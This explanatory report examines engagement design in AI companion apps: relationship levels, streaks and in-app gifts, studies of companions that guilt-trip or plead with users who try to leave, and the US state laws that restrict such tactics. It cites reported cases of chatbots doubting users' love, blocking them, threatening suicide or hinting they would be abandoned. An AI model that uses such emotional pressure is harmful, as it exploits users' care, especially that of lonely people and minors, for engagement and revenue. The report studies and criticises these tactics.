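| Replika | Yes | Yes | Clothes, furniture, appearance | Yes |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | Clothes, room, face and hair | Yes |
| HiWaifu | No | No | Mostly the look of the chat | Yes |
| Nomi | No | No | None | Yes |

In the three apps with levels, the level tracks the user's relationship with a particular character. Certain actions raise it, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". The same three apps give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on the page that sells subscriptions, so users who collect it are likely to see the subscription offers daily.

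In-app shops let users buy things for the companion. In Replika, the character stands in the background of the subscription screens and responds warmly when the user buys it something.

Game researchers use the term "playing by appointment" for designs that get people to play on the game's schedule instead of their own. All five apps do this in some form. Those without daily rewards still prompt users to return, for example with notifications or messages in which the character worries about their absence.

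The annotators sometimes disagreed about what counts as a dark pattern. In the category for patterns that earlier research had not described, they disagreed about 12% of the entries, twice the average rate. They were divided over locking features behind levels and over a character's message of thanks after a purchase, both of which are central to the question of effort. The total of 276 is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

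The researchers also saw only what new users see, because their sessions were too short to reach the higher levels or build up a long shared history. The apps may have changed since. The researchers did not measure how the features affect users, so their view that relationship levels ultimately exist to make money is an interpretation of the design, though a reasonable one. They searched 13,984 Google Play reviews and found some complaints about unclear prices and subscriptions that users could not cancel, but reviews are weak evidence of whether levels make people fonder of a character.

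### From a message to a new sofa

Replika's help pages explain how its system works from the user's side:

1. The user chats and earns experience points, or XP. There is no daily limit, according to Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* Set tasks called Quests, such as dressing the character or exchanging photos, earn more XP along with coins and "unique gifts hidden in mysterious spheres".
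2. XP raises the level, and each new level pays coins. Replika gives the example of 20 coins at Level 3, with bigger payments at every tenth level. Subscribers also receive gems, a second currency that anyone can buy with real money and convert into coins.
3. Opening the app each day pays a further reward. On the seventh consecutive day the user gets a surprise from the shop, and the count starts again.
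4. The user spends coins or gems on clothes, furniture or changes to the character's personality. To make the companion sassier, for instance, the user has to buy the "Sassy" trait, because Replika does not award traits for chatting.

Replika also tells users that the AI will know them noticeably better by Level 30 and will be well established at around Level 50. The level records how much the user has chatted, and over the same period the companion gathers memories and feedback that make it suit them better. If a company gave a new user a Level 50 character, it would have no memories of that user. If long-standing users are more attached, the memories are a more likely cause than the level, although the level may encourage users to keep talking long enough for the memories to build up.

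Replika also ties the character's mood to what the user does, which makes chatting and spending look like acts of care. The company promises that more interaction means "a happier Replika". The mood also depends on how many gifts or coins the user gives, according to *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

In *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*, Replika's chief executive, Klochko (2026), writes that the company wants to help users "flourish in real life", perhaps by nudging them to text a long-lost friend. However, users earn XP for messaging Replika and none for texting that friend.

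The Grok app, from Elon Musk's company xAI, uses a similar system for its companions, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, reports that users raise their relationship level by talking to the companions and doing things the companions "like". Keeping up a streak unlocks clothing for the character.

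Rewarding users for doing what the companion likes gives them a reason to learn its tastes, which is part of getting to know anyone. But if Ani has the same tastes for every subscriber, what a user learns about her applies equally to every other copy. Common Sense Media concludes that these features create dependency and unhealthy attachment. Its testers used accounts set up as if they belonged to teenagers, which is a good way to find out what a product does, but they did not follow real users to see who became dependent.

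### Why designers want users to invest

Many designers learned to think about effort from *Hooked*, a 2014 book by the writer and consultant Nir Eyal. His Hook model describes a habit-forming product as a loop with four stages. A trigger prompts the user to take a simple action, which brings an unpredictable reward. The user then invests time, data, effort or money, which improves the next visit.

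Replika fits the model closely. A notification arrives, the user opens the app and chats, and completing a Quest earns a mystery gift. The user then furnishes the room or tells the companion more about their life, so the next visit begins with a nicer room or a companion that has more information about them.

Eyal argues that investment should bring people back because they value what they have worked on, like to act consistently with their past behavior, and change their preferences to avoid dissonance. The experiments with boxes and Lego give some support to the first reason, but the evidence for dissonance is much weaker than it looked in 2014.

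The Hook model can work even if Eyal is wrong about dissonance, because an investment can make the product more useful. People keep returning to an app that holds ten years of their photographs, though few of them love it. The model is also a theory of habit, so even if it worked perfectly, it would explain why someone opens Replika every morning but would not show that they would miss the character.

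### Streaks

A streak rewards the user for not missing a day. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) define it as doing something at least three times in a row. According to the University of Delaware, they became interested in streaks when a man they knew stopped doing an activity because he had forgotten to track it the week before.

The researchers ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants in total, according to their article in Campaign Middle East. People were more likely to repeat a behaviour if a log highlighted an unbroken streak than if it highlighted a broken one, regardless of what they had actually done. Two people with the same history could therefore behave differently if their logs highlighted different parts of it.

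Silverman and Barasch argue that this happens because keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself. The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for breaking the streak and weaker when they could repair it.

The experiments compared unbroken streaks with broken ones, so part of the difference may come from broken streaks discouraging people. Streaks are therefore risky for a companion app, because they may bring users back for months and then give them a reason to leave the first time they fall ill or lose their phone. Replika's version is less risky because the count restarts every week, so a missed day can erase at most six days' progress. Someone with a 200-day streak has much more reason to keep it going and to be discouraged if it breaks.

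A missed day can also help show whether a user is attached to the companion or to the streak. After a day apart, a user attached to the companion should be keener to see it, while one who cares about the streak should be less keen because the streak is broken. An app company could check this in its own records by comparing users with and without a visible streak who missed a day by accident, for example during a server failure.

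Barasch has described streaks as a win-win. She told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that people who log an activity are usually trying to accomplish something, and that for companies, "engagement means money". The benefit of a daily streak is less obvious for someone talking to a companion than for someone learning French, unless the companion's user wanted to talk every day anyway.

### Staying because of what one would lose

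The psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed the investment model in the 1980s to explain why people stay in relationships, including unhappy ones. As *Walk the Line*, a study of monogamy, describes it, commitment rises with satisfaction, rises with the investments a person would lose if the relationship ended, and falls with the quality of the alternatives. In its simplest form:

commitment = satisfaction + investments − alternatives

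Studies estimate separate weights for satisfaction, investment and alternatives, but this example weights them equally for simplicity. Suppose Ana scores her companion 8 for satisfaction, has invested 1, and rates her best alternative 3. Her commitment is 8 + 1 − 3 = 6. Ben scores his companion only 3 for satisfaction, but he has invested 6 in levels, outfits and purchases, and also rates his best alternative 3. His commitment is 3 + 6 − 3 = 6, so he and Ana are equally likely to stay.

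If a rival app offered to import everything they have built up, Ana and Ben would no longer lose their investments by leaving. Ana's commitment would fall to 5 and Ben's to 0, because only his investments had kept him there. Effort justification instead predicts that Ben's investments will have raised his satisfaction, so he would hesitate to leave even if he could take everything with him. The investment model can explain why users stay with a demanding companion even if dissonance has not raised their satisfaction.

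*Love, marriage, pregnancy*, a study by Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick, applied the model to AI companions. The researchers surveyed 29 Replika users aged 16 to 72, all of whom described their relationship with the chatbot as romantic, according to Futurism's *Crotch Spawn*. Some had role-played marriage and pregnancy, and one woman had edited pictures to show herself and her companion together. The researchers saw these rituals as investments in the relationship, The Debrief reports.

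The interpretation is plausible, but the survey does not test it. People already devoted to a companion have good reason to make wedding pictures, so the investment may result from the commitment. The sample also included nobody who had invested heavily and then left. A proper test would measure satisfaction, investments and alternatives in a large group of users, then follow them for several months to see who quit.

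Shared history is the hardest investment to classify. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats it as a source of lock-in. It argues that people who have spent years with one AI will find it hard to switch, because a new system would know nothing about them and they would have to teach it their preferences again. On this view, a right to move one's data to another provider would make switching easier.

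Some users don't think a transfer would be enough. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user said that a copy rebuilt in a different app would not "feel like the same companion". That is closer to attachment, because the user wants that particular companion.

Attachment and lock-in can also reinforce each other. Another user in the same study, who described becoming emotionally attached, wrote, "I kept renewing the paid plan because losing access felt unbearable." In this case, the attachment came first and led to the recurring payments.

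### Attachment or lock-in

No study has separated the effects of these features on companion users, so the judgements in this table are inferences from the features' design and the evidence on effort, ownership and streaks.

| Feature | Could it deepen attachment? | Could it lock users in? |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship levels | Not much by themselves | Yes, if the level is worthless in other apps |
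| Daily rewards | Only by bringing people back to talk | Slightly, since each reward is small |
| Long streaks | Probably not, as the goal is the streak | Yes, until the streak breaks |
| Clothes and furniture | Possibly, through pride and ownership | Yes, because the purchases stay in the app |
| Leftover currency | No | Yes, a little |
| Messages about absence | Possibly, if users take them as affection | Not directly |
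| Shared memories | Yes | Yes |

Rauh and colleagues point out that users often end up with a currency balance too small to buy anything, which gives them a reason to earn or buy more.

Even a feature that produces only lock-in or habit may lead to attachment indirectly. A user who opens the app for ten free coins may stay to talk for an hour, and after three months of this may turn to the companion when upset. The conversations would have created the bond, with the coins only prompting them, so a user who talked as much without ever collecting coins should be just as attached. This explains how daily tasks could deepen attachment more convincingly than effort justification does, because it doesn't require anyone to find the app a chore.

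Coins earned for completing tasks give users an outside reason for their effort, as the $20 did in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. Under effort justification, an app that rewards every task should therefore produce less affection than one that requires the same tasks without reward, although rewards did not have the predicted effect in Kamau's initiation study.

How much coins weaken effort justification depends on what they are worth to the user. Twenty coins for reaching Level 3 may be more like the $1 that other students received, which was enough to get someone to do a task but not enough to explain spending an evening on it. If so, small prizes could leave effort justification intact while large ones remove it.

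What the coins buy also matters. A sofa for a Replika's room, unlike a gift card, is worth something only to a person who already cares a little about the Replika, so a user who completes tasks to get one can hardly cite it as proof that they don't care. Coins that unlock more messages or better pictures are a more ordinary payment.

### Finch and tasks done for the user's own good

Finch is a self-care app with a virtual bird that grows as users complete short exercises. Its App Store listing includes the line "take care of your pet by taking care of yourself". Users can set their own goals or choose suggestions such as exercising, tidying up or contacting loved ones, according to Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation. Each completed task earns "rainbow stones", which buy clothes and furniture for the bird. A paid version costs £70.99 a year.

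Finch's mechanics, including the furniture, are nearly the same as Replika's. Replika users earn points mainly by spending time in the app, whereas Finch users can earn them by going for a walk. Users of either app would lose their decorations if it closed, but those who had walked for points in Finch would still have had the exercise.

Finch could be just as hard to leave, and its users could become just as fond of their bird. But users have a good reason for their effort besides the bird, such as a tidy kitchen. Because that justifies the work, dissonance theory gives little reason to expect the effort to make them fonder of the bird.

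No randomised trial of Finch seems to exist, which is normal for such apps. *The Impact of a Gamified Mobile Mental Health App (eQuoo) on Resilience* reports that 2% of digital products in app stores have been through one. The paper describes a trial of a different app, eQuoo, a game that teaches psychological skills. Researchers randomly assigned 1,165 students at British universities to eQuoo, a conventional therapy app or a waiting list. Over five weeks, resilience increased significantly among the eQuoo users but not in the other two groups, and the eQuoo users' anxiety and depression also fell. But eQuoo differs from the therapy app in its lessons as well as its game, so the trial does not show that the game caused the better results.

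A small earlier study, *An Exploratory Study of Health Habit Formation Through Gamification* (2017), isolated the game elements better by comparing two versions of an app that encourages people to drink enough water, one with game elements and one without. After four weeks, 25% of the people with the game elements were still keeping up the habit, compared with about 10% of those without them. Game elements may therefore help people persist, though most people lapsed even with them.

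*FocusBuddy* (2026) describes an artificial pet built into a water-bottle case, which users look after by drinking and getting up from their desks. Twenty undergraduates who used it reported drinking more, moving more and sitting for shorter stretches. They wrote favourably about it when its prompts let them concentrate, but when prompts interrupted their work, the pet's displays of feeling "manufactured guilt", even though the habits it encouraged were good for them.

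## Companions that say they need their users

A chatbot has more ways to make its user feel guilty than a virtual pet on a water bottle does. It can say that it is lonely, ask whether the user really loves it and beg them not to leave. Some of the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study had companions that did all of this.

The researchers found participants through Reddit, Discord and RedNote, and by contacting people who had written publicly about dating an AI. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries for about an hour each. Thirteen then shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers did not have to rely only on people's memories of what the companions had written.

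### Asking for reassurance

One woman started her mornings by telling her companion, a character on the app Maoxiang, that she loved him. He would ask her "over and over" whether she meant it or only stayed because he was useful to her, and he kept doubting her when she swore that she loved him. She came to think that a companion might need company more than its user does, because it could feel alive only while they were talking. She suspected that his unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still felt responsible for him.

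A 24-year-old man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He had been seeking comfort, but within two messages he was trying to comfort ChatGPT by asking what was worrying it.

Other participants worked to placate their companions. One woman's companion on Character.AI, an app with millions of user-made characters, reacted jealously when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". Another woman's companion blocked her whenever they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. This is the study's clearest link between emotional work and revenue, although it does not show that the company planned the quarrels.

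Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns". These exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. Some are older than generative AI. A website uses mild social disapproval in this way when it labels the button for refusing a discount "No, I like paying full price". The definition concerns what users do, so a pattern can fit it without making anyone more attached. For example, the woman who paid to end a quarrel acted in the product's interest whether or not she became more attached to the companion.

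The interviews show that some users feel obliged to comfort a companion, but not how this affects their attachment. The woman with the doubting companion had been with him for more than a year, but she also said she turned to him more often because he always took her side, which could explain her loyalty equally well. Another participant's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. She left anyway, and the experience made her afraid to try another companion. There were sixteen participants, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships, so the interviews cannot show which reaction is more common.

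Users of Replika have described a similar sense of duty. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied emotional dependence on the app in *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2024). According to Knox and colleagues, the study found that users often felt compelled to attend to their companion's needs, including imagined ones.

Knox and colleagues also quote a Reddit user who had realised that a Replika's existence seemed to depend on their conversations. The user worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer log in, and had not spoken to it in the day or so since. They intended to go back, but feeling needed had, at least briefly, made them reluctant to talk to it.

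### Chatbots that begin with a crisis

In *Friend's AI chatbots have issues — and they want your help*, an article for The Verge, Robison (2024) reported on the start-up Friend. In late 2024, visitors to its website met a randomly generated character who opened the conversation with a personal crisis. "James" had just found out that his girlfriend was leading a double life. "Alice" had lost her job as an electrician and wanted someone to talk to. Another character had been mugged.

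Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, said this was deliberate, because people don't know what to say to a bot that opens with "Hey, what's up?" He also hoped that nurturing an AI would teach people to look after themselves. The characters could also block users. When one of Robison's colleagues taunted the character who had been mugged, it swore at him and blocked him. Schiffmann thought blocking made people respect the AI more.

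Robison observed that Friend's characters offered approval and trust "only if you'll work for it". Of the companions in this report, Friend therefore comes closest to the 1959 initiation experiment. But its characters also appear to be in trouble, so if users did become attached, the reason could be either the effort or sympathy for the character.

It is also unclear how many did. Schiffmann said that Friend had about 10,000 users and that the most enthusiastic chatted for 10 hours or more at a time. One asked him whether their companion, Donald, would be the same after moving to the company's pendant or "just a copy with the same name and persona". That user clearly cared about a particular companion. But these examples come from Schiffmann, the company's founder, who admitted that he could not talk to the bots for hours himself. There is also no count of the visitors who did not take James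 seriously and left.

### Why need might matter more than work

De Freitas explains the pull of a needy companion with two systems from attachment theory. The attachment system makes people seek comfort when they are distressed, and the caregiving system makes them offer it when somebody else seems distressed or vulnerable. A favourite celebrity or a treasured object may engage the first, but neither can ask a particular fan or owner for help. An AI companion can engage both, so leaving it can mean giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who appears to be suffering.

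The idea goes back to the Tamagotchi era. In the 1990s the sociologist Sherry Turkle argued that machines that ask for care push people's "Darwinian buttons", as Karpas (2026) recounts in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. People respond to being needed even if they know the machine understands nothing.

Knox and colleagues make a related argument about what they call a propensity to engender protectiveness. They suggest that expressions of fear, suffering or need trigger protective instincts, which may make users feel guilty and put the companion ahead of themselves. At the extreme, people might refuse to switch off an AI companion they believed to be dangerous. The researchers present these as hypotheses. They would make an exception for AI pets that exist to be cared for, provided the benefits clearly outweigh the harms.

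In a 2018 experiment, people could switch off a small humanoid robot called Nao. When the robot fearfully objected, people left it on more often than when it made no objection, and many gave compassion as a reason. Leaving a robot on takes no work, so effort cannot explain the result. But leaving it on is a much weaker response than becoming attached to it.

If these accounts are right, a companion's apparent need should matter more to attachment than the work its user does. The table shows how this prediction differs from that of effort justification. Both predictions are inferences from the theories, and no study has directly compared them.

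| Situation | Effort justification | Caregiving account |
|---|---|---|
| One kind word calms a companion that seems desperate | Little effect, because there is little effort to justify | A stronger bond |
| The user does an hour of dull chores for a contented companion | A higher opinion of the companion | Little effect, because it does not seem to need help |
| The user earns valuable prizes for helping | A weaker effect | Much the same effect, if the need still seems real |
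| The user decides that the distress is a sales tactic | Little change, because the hours still need justifying | A much weaker effect |

In everyday use, the effect of a companion's expressed need is hard to separate from the effect of the user's effort, because a user who feels sorry for a companion will probably spend more time soothing it. The woman who kept swearing that she loved her companion is an even harder case, because she may also have been persuading herself that she did.

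De Freitas makes two further predictions. The first is that a display of distress should make people more reluctant to leave if they are already attached to the companion, because they have more at stake. The second is that, if the caregiving account is right, feeling responsible for the AI should help explain why some people withdraw from human company as they use a companion more, even after researchers control for the comfort they get from it. On this view, a person has a limited amount of care to give, and some of what would have gone to friends and family goes to the companion. He suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, since they have fewer others to look after.

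### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas's main evidence for the caregiving account is an earlier study of how companions respond when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer chats.

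The researchers then tested six apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, averaging 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

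The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Human friends say this too, and some readers might not call it manipulation. Excluding those replies, about a quarter of all the replies from the five apps still used another tactic. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies, implied that leaving would hurt the companion, so open appeals to need were much rarer than manipulative replies overall.

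To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with a polite goodbye or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to 10 minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

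| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

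Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The hint that Jessie had something more to say raised the number of messages more than 14-fold, though from a very low base, and added less than a minute and a half. The appeal to need had the smallest effect on both messages and time. It also made people much more inclined to quit the app, while the hint had no significant effect on that.

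Participants also rated how they felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity statistically explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, apparently because some stayed to argue, but it did not explain the extra time they spent. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increases. After the appeal to need, curiosity had the opposite effect, perhaps because a clingy bot seemed less worth listening to. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between messages.

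The study found no role for guilt, which is a problem for the caregiving account because that account roughly predicts guilt about abandoning someone. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on an existing relationship, and these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. This defence is reasonable, but it means the study does not show the caregiving system at work. In another experiment, the researchers compared 5-minute and 15-minute conversations and found no difference. But they used only the hint that arouses curiosity, so the result does not test whether attached users respond more to need.

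People's replies give the account a little more support. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. Just over half of the participants responded politely to the appeal to need, and about a fifth pushed back. One told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol". Another repeated that they had to go but kept comforting the bot, telling it that it had been "more than enough". Good manners could explain most of the polite replies, but the participant who comforted the bot seems to have felt some responsibility.

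The comparison with the neutral goodbye may also exaggerate the effect of manipulation. Jessie's polite farewell closed the conversation, whereas most of the manipulative replies left something unanswered. An innocent question such as "What are you doing tonight?" might also have kept people chatting for a while, so a fairer comparison would include one.

In a later summary of the research, De Freitas (2026) says the newer version of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they suspect manipulation. De Freitas told Karpas that people are poor at noticing when a chatbot uses their curiosity to manipulate them. Guilt trips are easier to spot, which may be why they work less well. If so, a company that only wants to keep people talking for another minute has little reason to make its companions needy.

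### A month with a friendly chatbot

Observing users for a few minutes after a farewell cannot show whether a bond is forming. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks to learn what happens when a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user.

They controlled how hard it tried with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. If *h* is the model's activity and *v* is the pattern, the altered activity is

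*h* + λ*v*,

where λ sets the dose. At λ = +1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to one of five doses and had them talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

As a measure of separation distress, participants rated each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Those with a relationship-seeking chatbot (a positive λ) scored 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with a relationship-avoiding one. They also rated the chatbot 10.3 points higher on how well it understood them, and relied on it slightly more. These effects were strongest at a moderate setting, about λ = 0.5. The most intense version put some people off, which fits the hostile reactions to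 Jessie's pleading, although intense friendliness is not the same as neediness.

The researchers gave everyone the same schedule, so the friendlier chatbots raised a marker of attachment without requiring more sessions. This is good evidence that attachment can grow without extra effort. It is weaker evidence for the caregiving account, because the steering vector changed humour, emotion, life stories and personal interest together, and the researchers did not test expressions of need separately.

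Liking and attachment also followed different trends. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting grew in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People with the colder chatbots gradually found them more engaging. Effort justification would predict this, because they had spent hours talking to dull chatbots, but they may just have got used to the style.

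Kirk and colleagues also checked what participants said about themselves against their behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They had reported much more separation distress than those who did not (65.6 points, compared with 35.9). But participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to relationship-seeking chatbots overall, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. A goodbye may therefore express politeness or a wish for closure as well as attachment.

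The researchers also varied whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, and this made little difference to most outcomes. This is some evidence against the idea that shared memories bind people to companions such as Replika. However, a month may be too short for memories to matter, and the friendlier chatbots seemed more personal even without this memory.

After four weeks, relationship-seeking chatbots had produced no detectable change in participants' emotional or social health. Yet 23% of all participants had come to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The participants were ordinary adults who talked to their chatbot for a few minutes a day, so the results may understate the effects on lonely people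 who talk for hours.

### Where the neediness comes from

Users write some companion characters, so a needy message can look like a company's tactic even if nobody at the company chose it. Another user wrote the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a novel who had a mental illness. Character.AI has also hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend", according to Knox and colleagues, and people who choose it presumably want some jealousy. The company did not write the suicide threat, but it still decides whether such characters may threaten self-harm.

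This also affects the farewell audit. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters from those shown on screen. Some of the manipulation they recorded may therefore reflect the kinds of characters users like to write and talk to. These three apps included the two with the highest rates of manipulation.

Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok. The worry that a student would "stop talking" came from ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about how companion companies design their characters. Knox and colleagues suggest that language models may pick up anxious and jealous behaviour from the fiction and online posts in their training data.

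Later training could strengthen a model's tendency to seek a relationship with its user. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones sought relationships more. The typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at a relationship-seeking dose (λ) of about 0.3, close to the dose that produced the most attachment. They note that developers usually train models on people's preferences in brief conversations, which is when relationship-seeking is most appealing. A model could therefore become warmer or clingier without anyone asking for it.

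Friend is the clearest case of deliberate design, because its founder said it was deliberate. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the behaviour of the apps in the farewell study comes from training, the developers' instructions or something else. Flourish gave no manipulative replies, which suggests that companies can avoid the behaviour, whatever its cause. An auditor with access to a company's systems could find out more by sending the same goodbyes to its model with and without the company's instructions. If the model pleaded only with the instructions, the company would have introduced the behaviour; if it pleaded both times, the behaviour would already have been in the model and the company would have failed to remove it.

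## How laws treat engagement design in companions

American states have begun to hold companies responsible when their AI companions are needy, whatever the cause. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the companion is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to help. Neither duty limits demands for effort, because a companion can disclose that it is an AI and still ask for a gift in its next message. The limits come from additional rules on engagement, which mostly protect minors.

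### The clause California dropped

A July 2025 draft of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users of any age "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Companies would also have had to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, described the restriction on rewards as a ban on a "variable reinforcement schedule", which is how slot machines pay out.

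The part about unpredictable timing might not have covered Replika's weekly surprise, because users know when it will come. The part about encouraging use would have covered almost any daily reward or streak, and perhaps an ordinary notification.

The Assembly then narrowed the bill considerably, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), and the clause disappeared. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains nothing about rewards, engagement or gifts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. That may shorten long sessions, but an app designed to be used for five minutes every day would never have to show the reminder. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law "heavily watered down" after pressure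 from industry, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

### Washington's list of techniques

Washington State went further with House Bill 2225. The governor signed it in March 2026, as MLex's *Washington state enacts two AI safety, disclosure laws* (2026) reported, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a company knows that a user is under 18 or directs its companion at minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight of these techniques, several of which involve demanding effort from the user.

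| Effort demand | Wording in the bill | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily return | Prompting the user "to return for emotional support or companionship"; suggesting that the minor "needs to return frequently" | A notice that coins or a new task are waiting |
| Reassurance | Simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | The same feelings at any other time |
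| Payment | Soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | Outfits sold simply as outfits |
| Care routines | None | Feeding, cleaning and putting to bed |

Whether the clause on distress applies depends on timing. It would cover a companion that begs a teenager not to log off, but not one that asks every morning whether the teenager really loves it. It also wouldn't cover the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, in which the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. There is no distress in that hint, so Washington would probably have to rely on its ban on statements designed to discourage breaks.

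The eight techniques the law lists are examples, so a court could apply the law to others. But a technique must cause the companion "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship", and a streak may prolong use without doing that. A company could therefore defend its streaks by arguing that they only make users reluctant to leave the app.

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warned that complying with California's SB 243 would not be enough in Washington or Oregon, which both restrict manipulative engagement. Tobey and colleagues cite points and rewards as an example of what the state laws generally restrict for minors, so a narrower form of the idea California abandoned has survived in other states.

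Connecticut's law forbids companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A company in Washington can comply by taking reasonable precautions, even if its companion still occasionally pleads with a user. In Connecticut, the same company might have to bar minors altogether, because it is hard to show that a language model cannot produce a particular kind of message.

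### California's second attempt

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), it commemorates Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, whose main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

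The text, reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses almost the same words as Washington's about gifts and frequent return. It covers reassurance more broadly. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is "capable of emotion", so a claim to be lonely breaks the rule whenever it is made. The law also covers encouraging a child to rely on the companion for emotional support.

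Some of the law's default settings make a companion's demands that users come back less effective. Push notifications are off, sessions are limited to an hour, and a child can chat for at most two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Without notifications, an app loses its usual way of calling users back, but a child could still feed a digital pet every day well within the time limits.

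The law prohibits dark patterns only in the interfaces for the safety features and controls that it requires. It defines a dark pattern as a design choice that substantially impairs "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", which sounds broad enough to include some levels and streaks. The prohibition covers a confusing menu that hides the parental controls, for example, but it does not stop a company from requiring users to reach Level 30 before a companion shows affection.

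SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, including break reminders every three hours. California laws usually take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the reminders appear to lapse six months before the new duties begin.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A child who spends $30 on gifts for a companion would have no claim for the money alone. An earlier version of the bill would also have allowed punitive damages and required companies to ensure that companions posed no unreasonable risk to minors, according to the bill's history on CalMatters (2026).

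### New York bans the feelings

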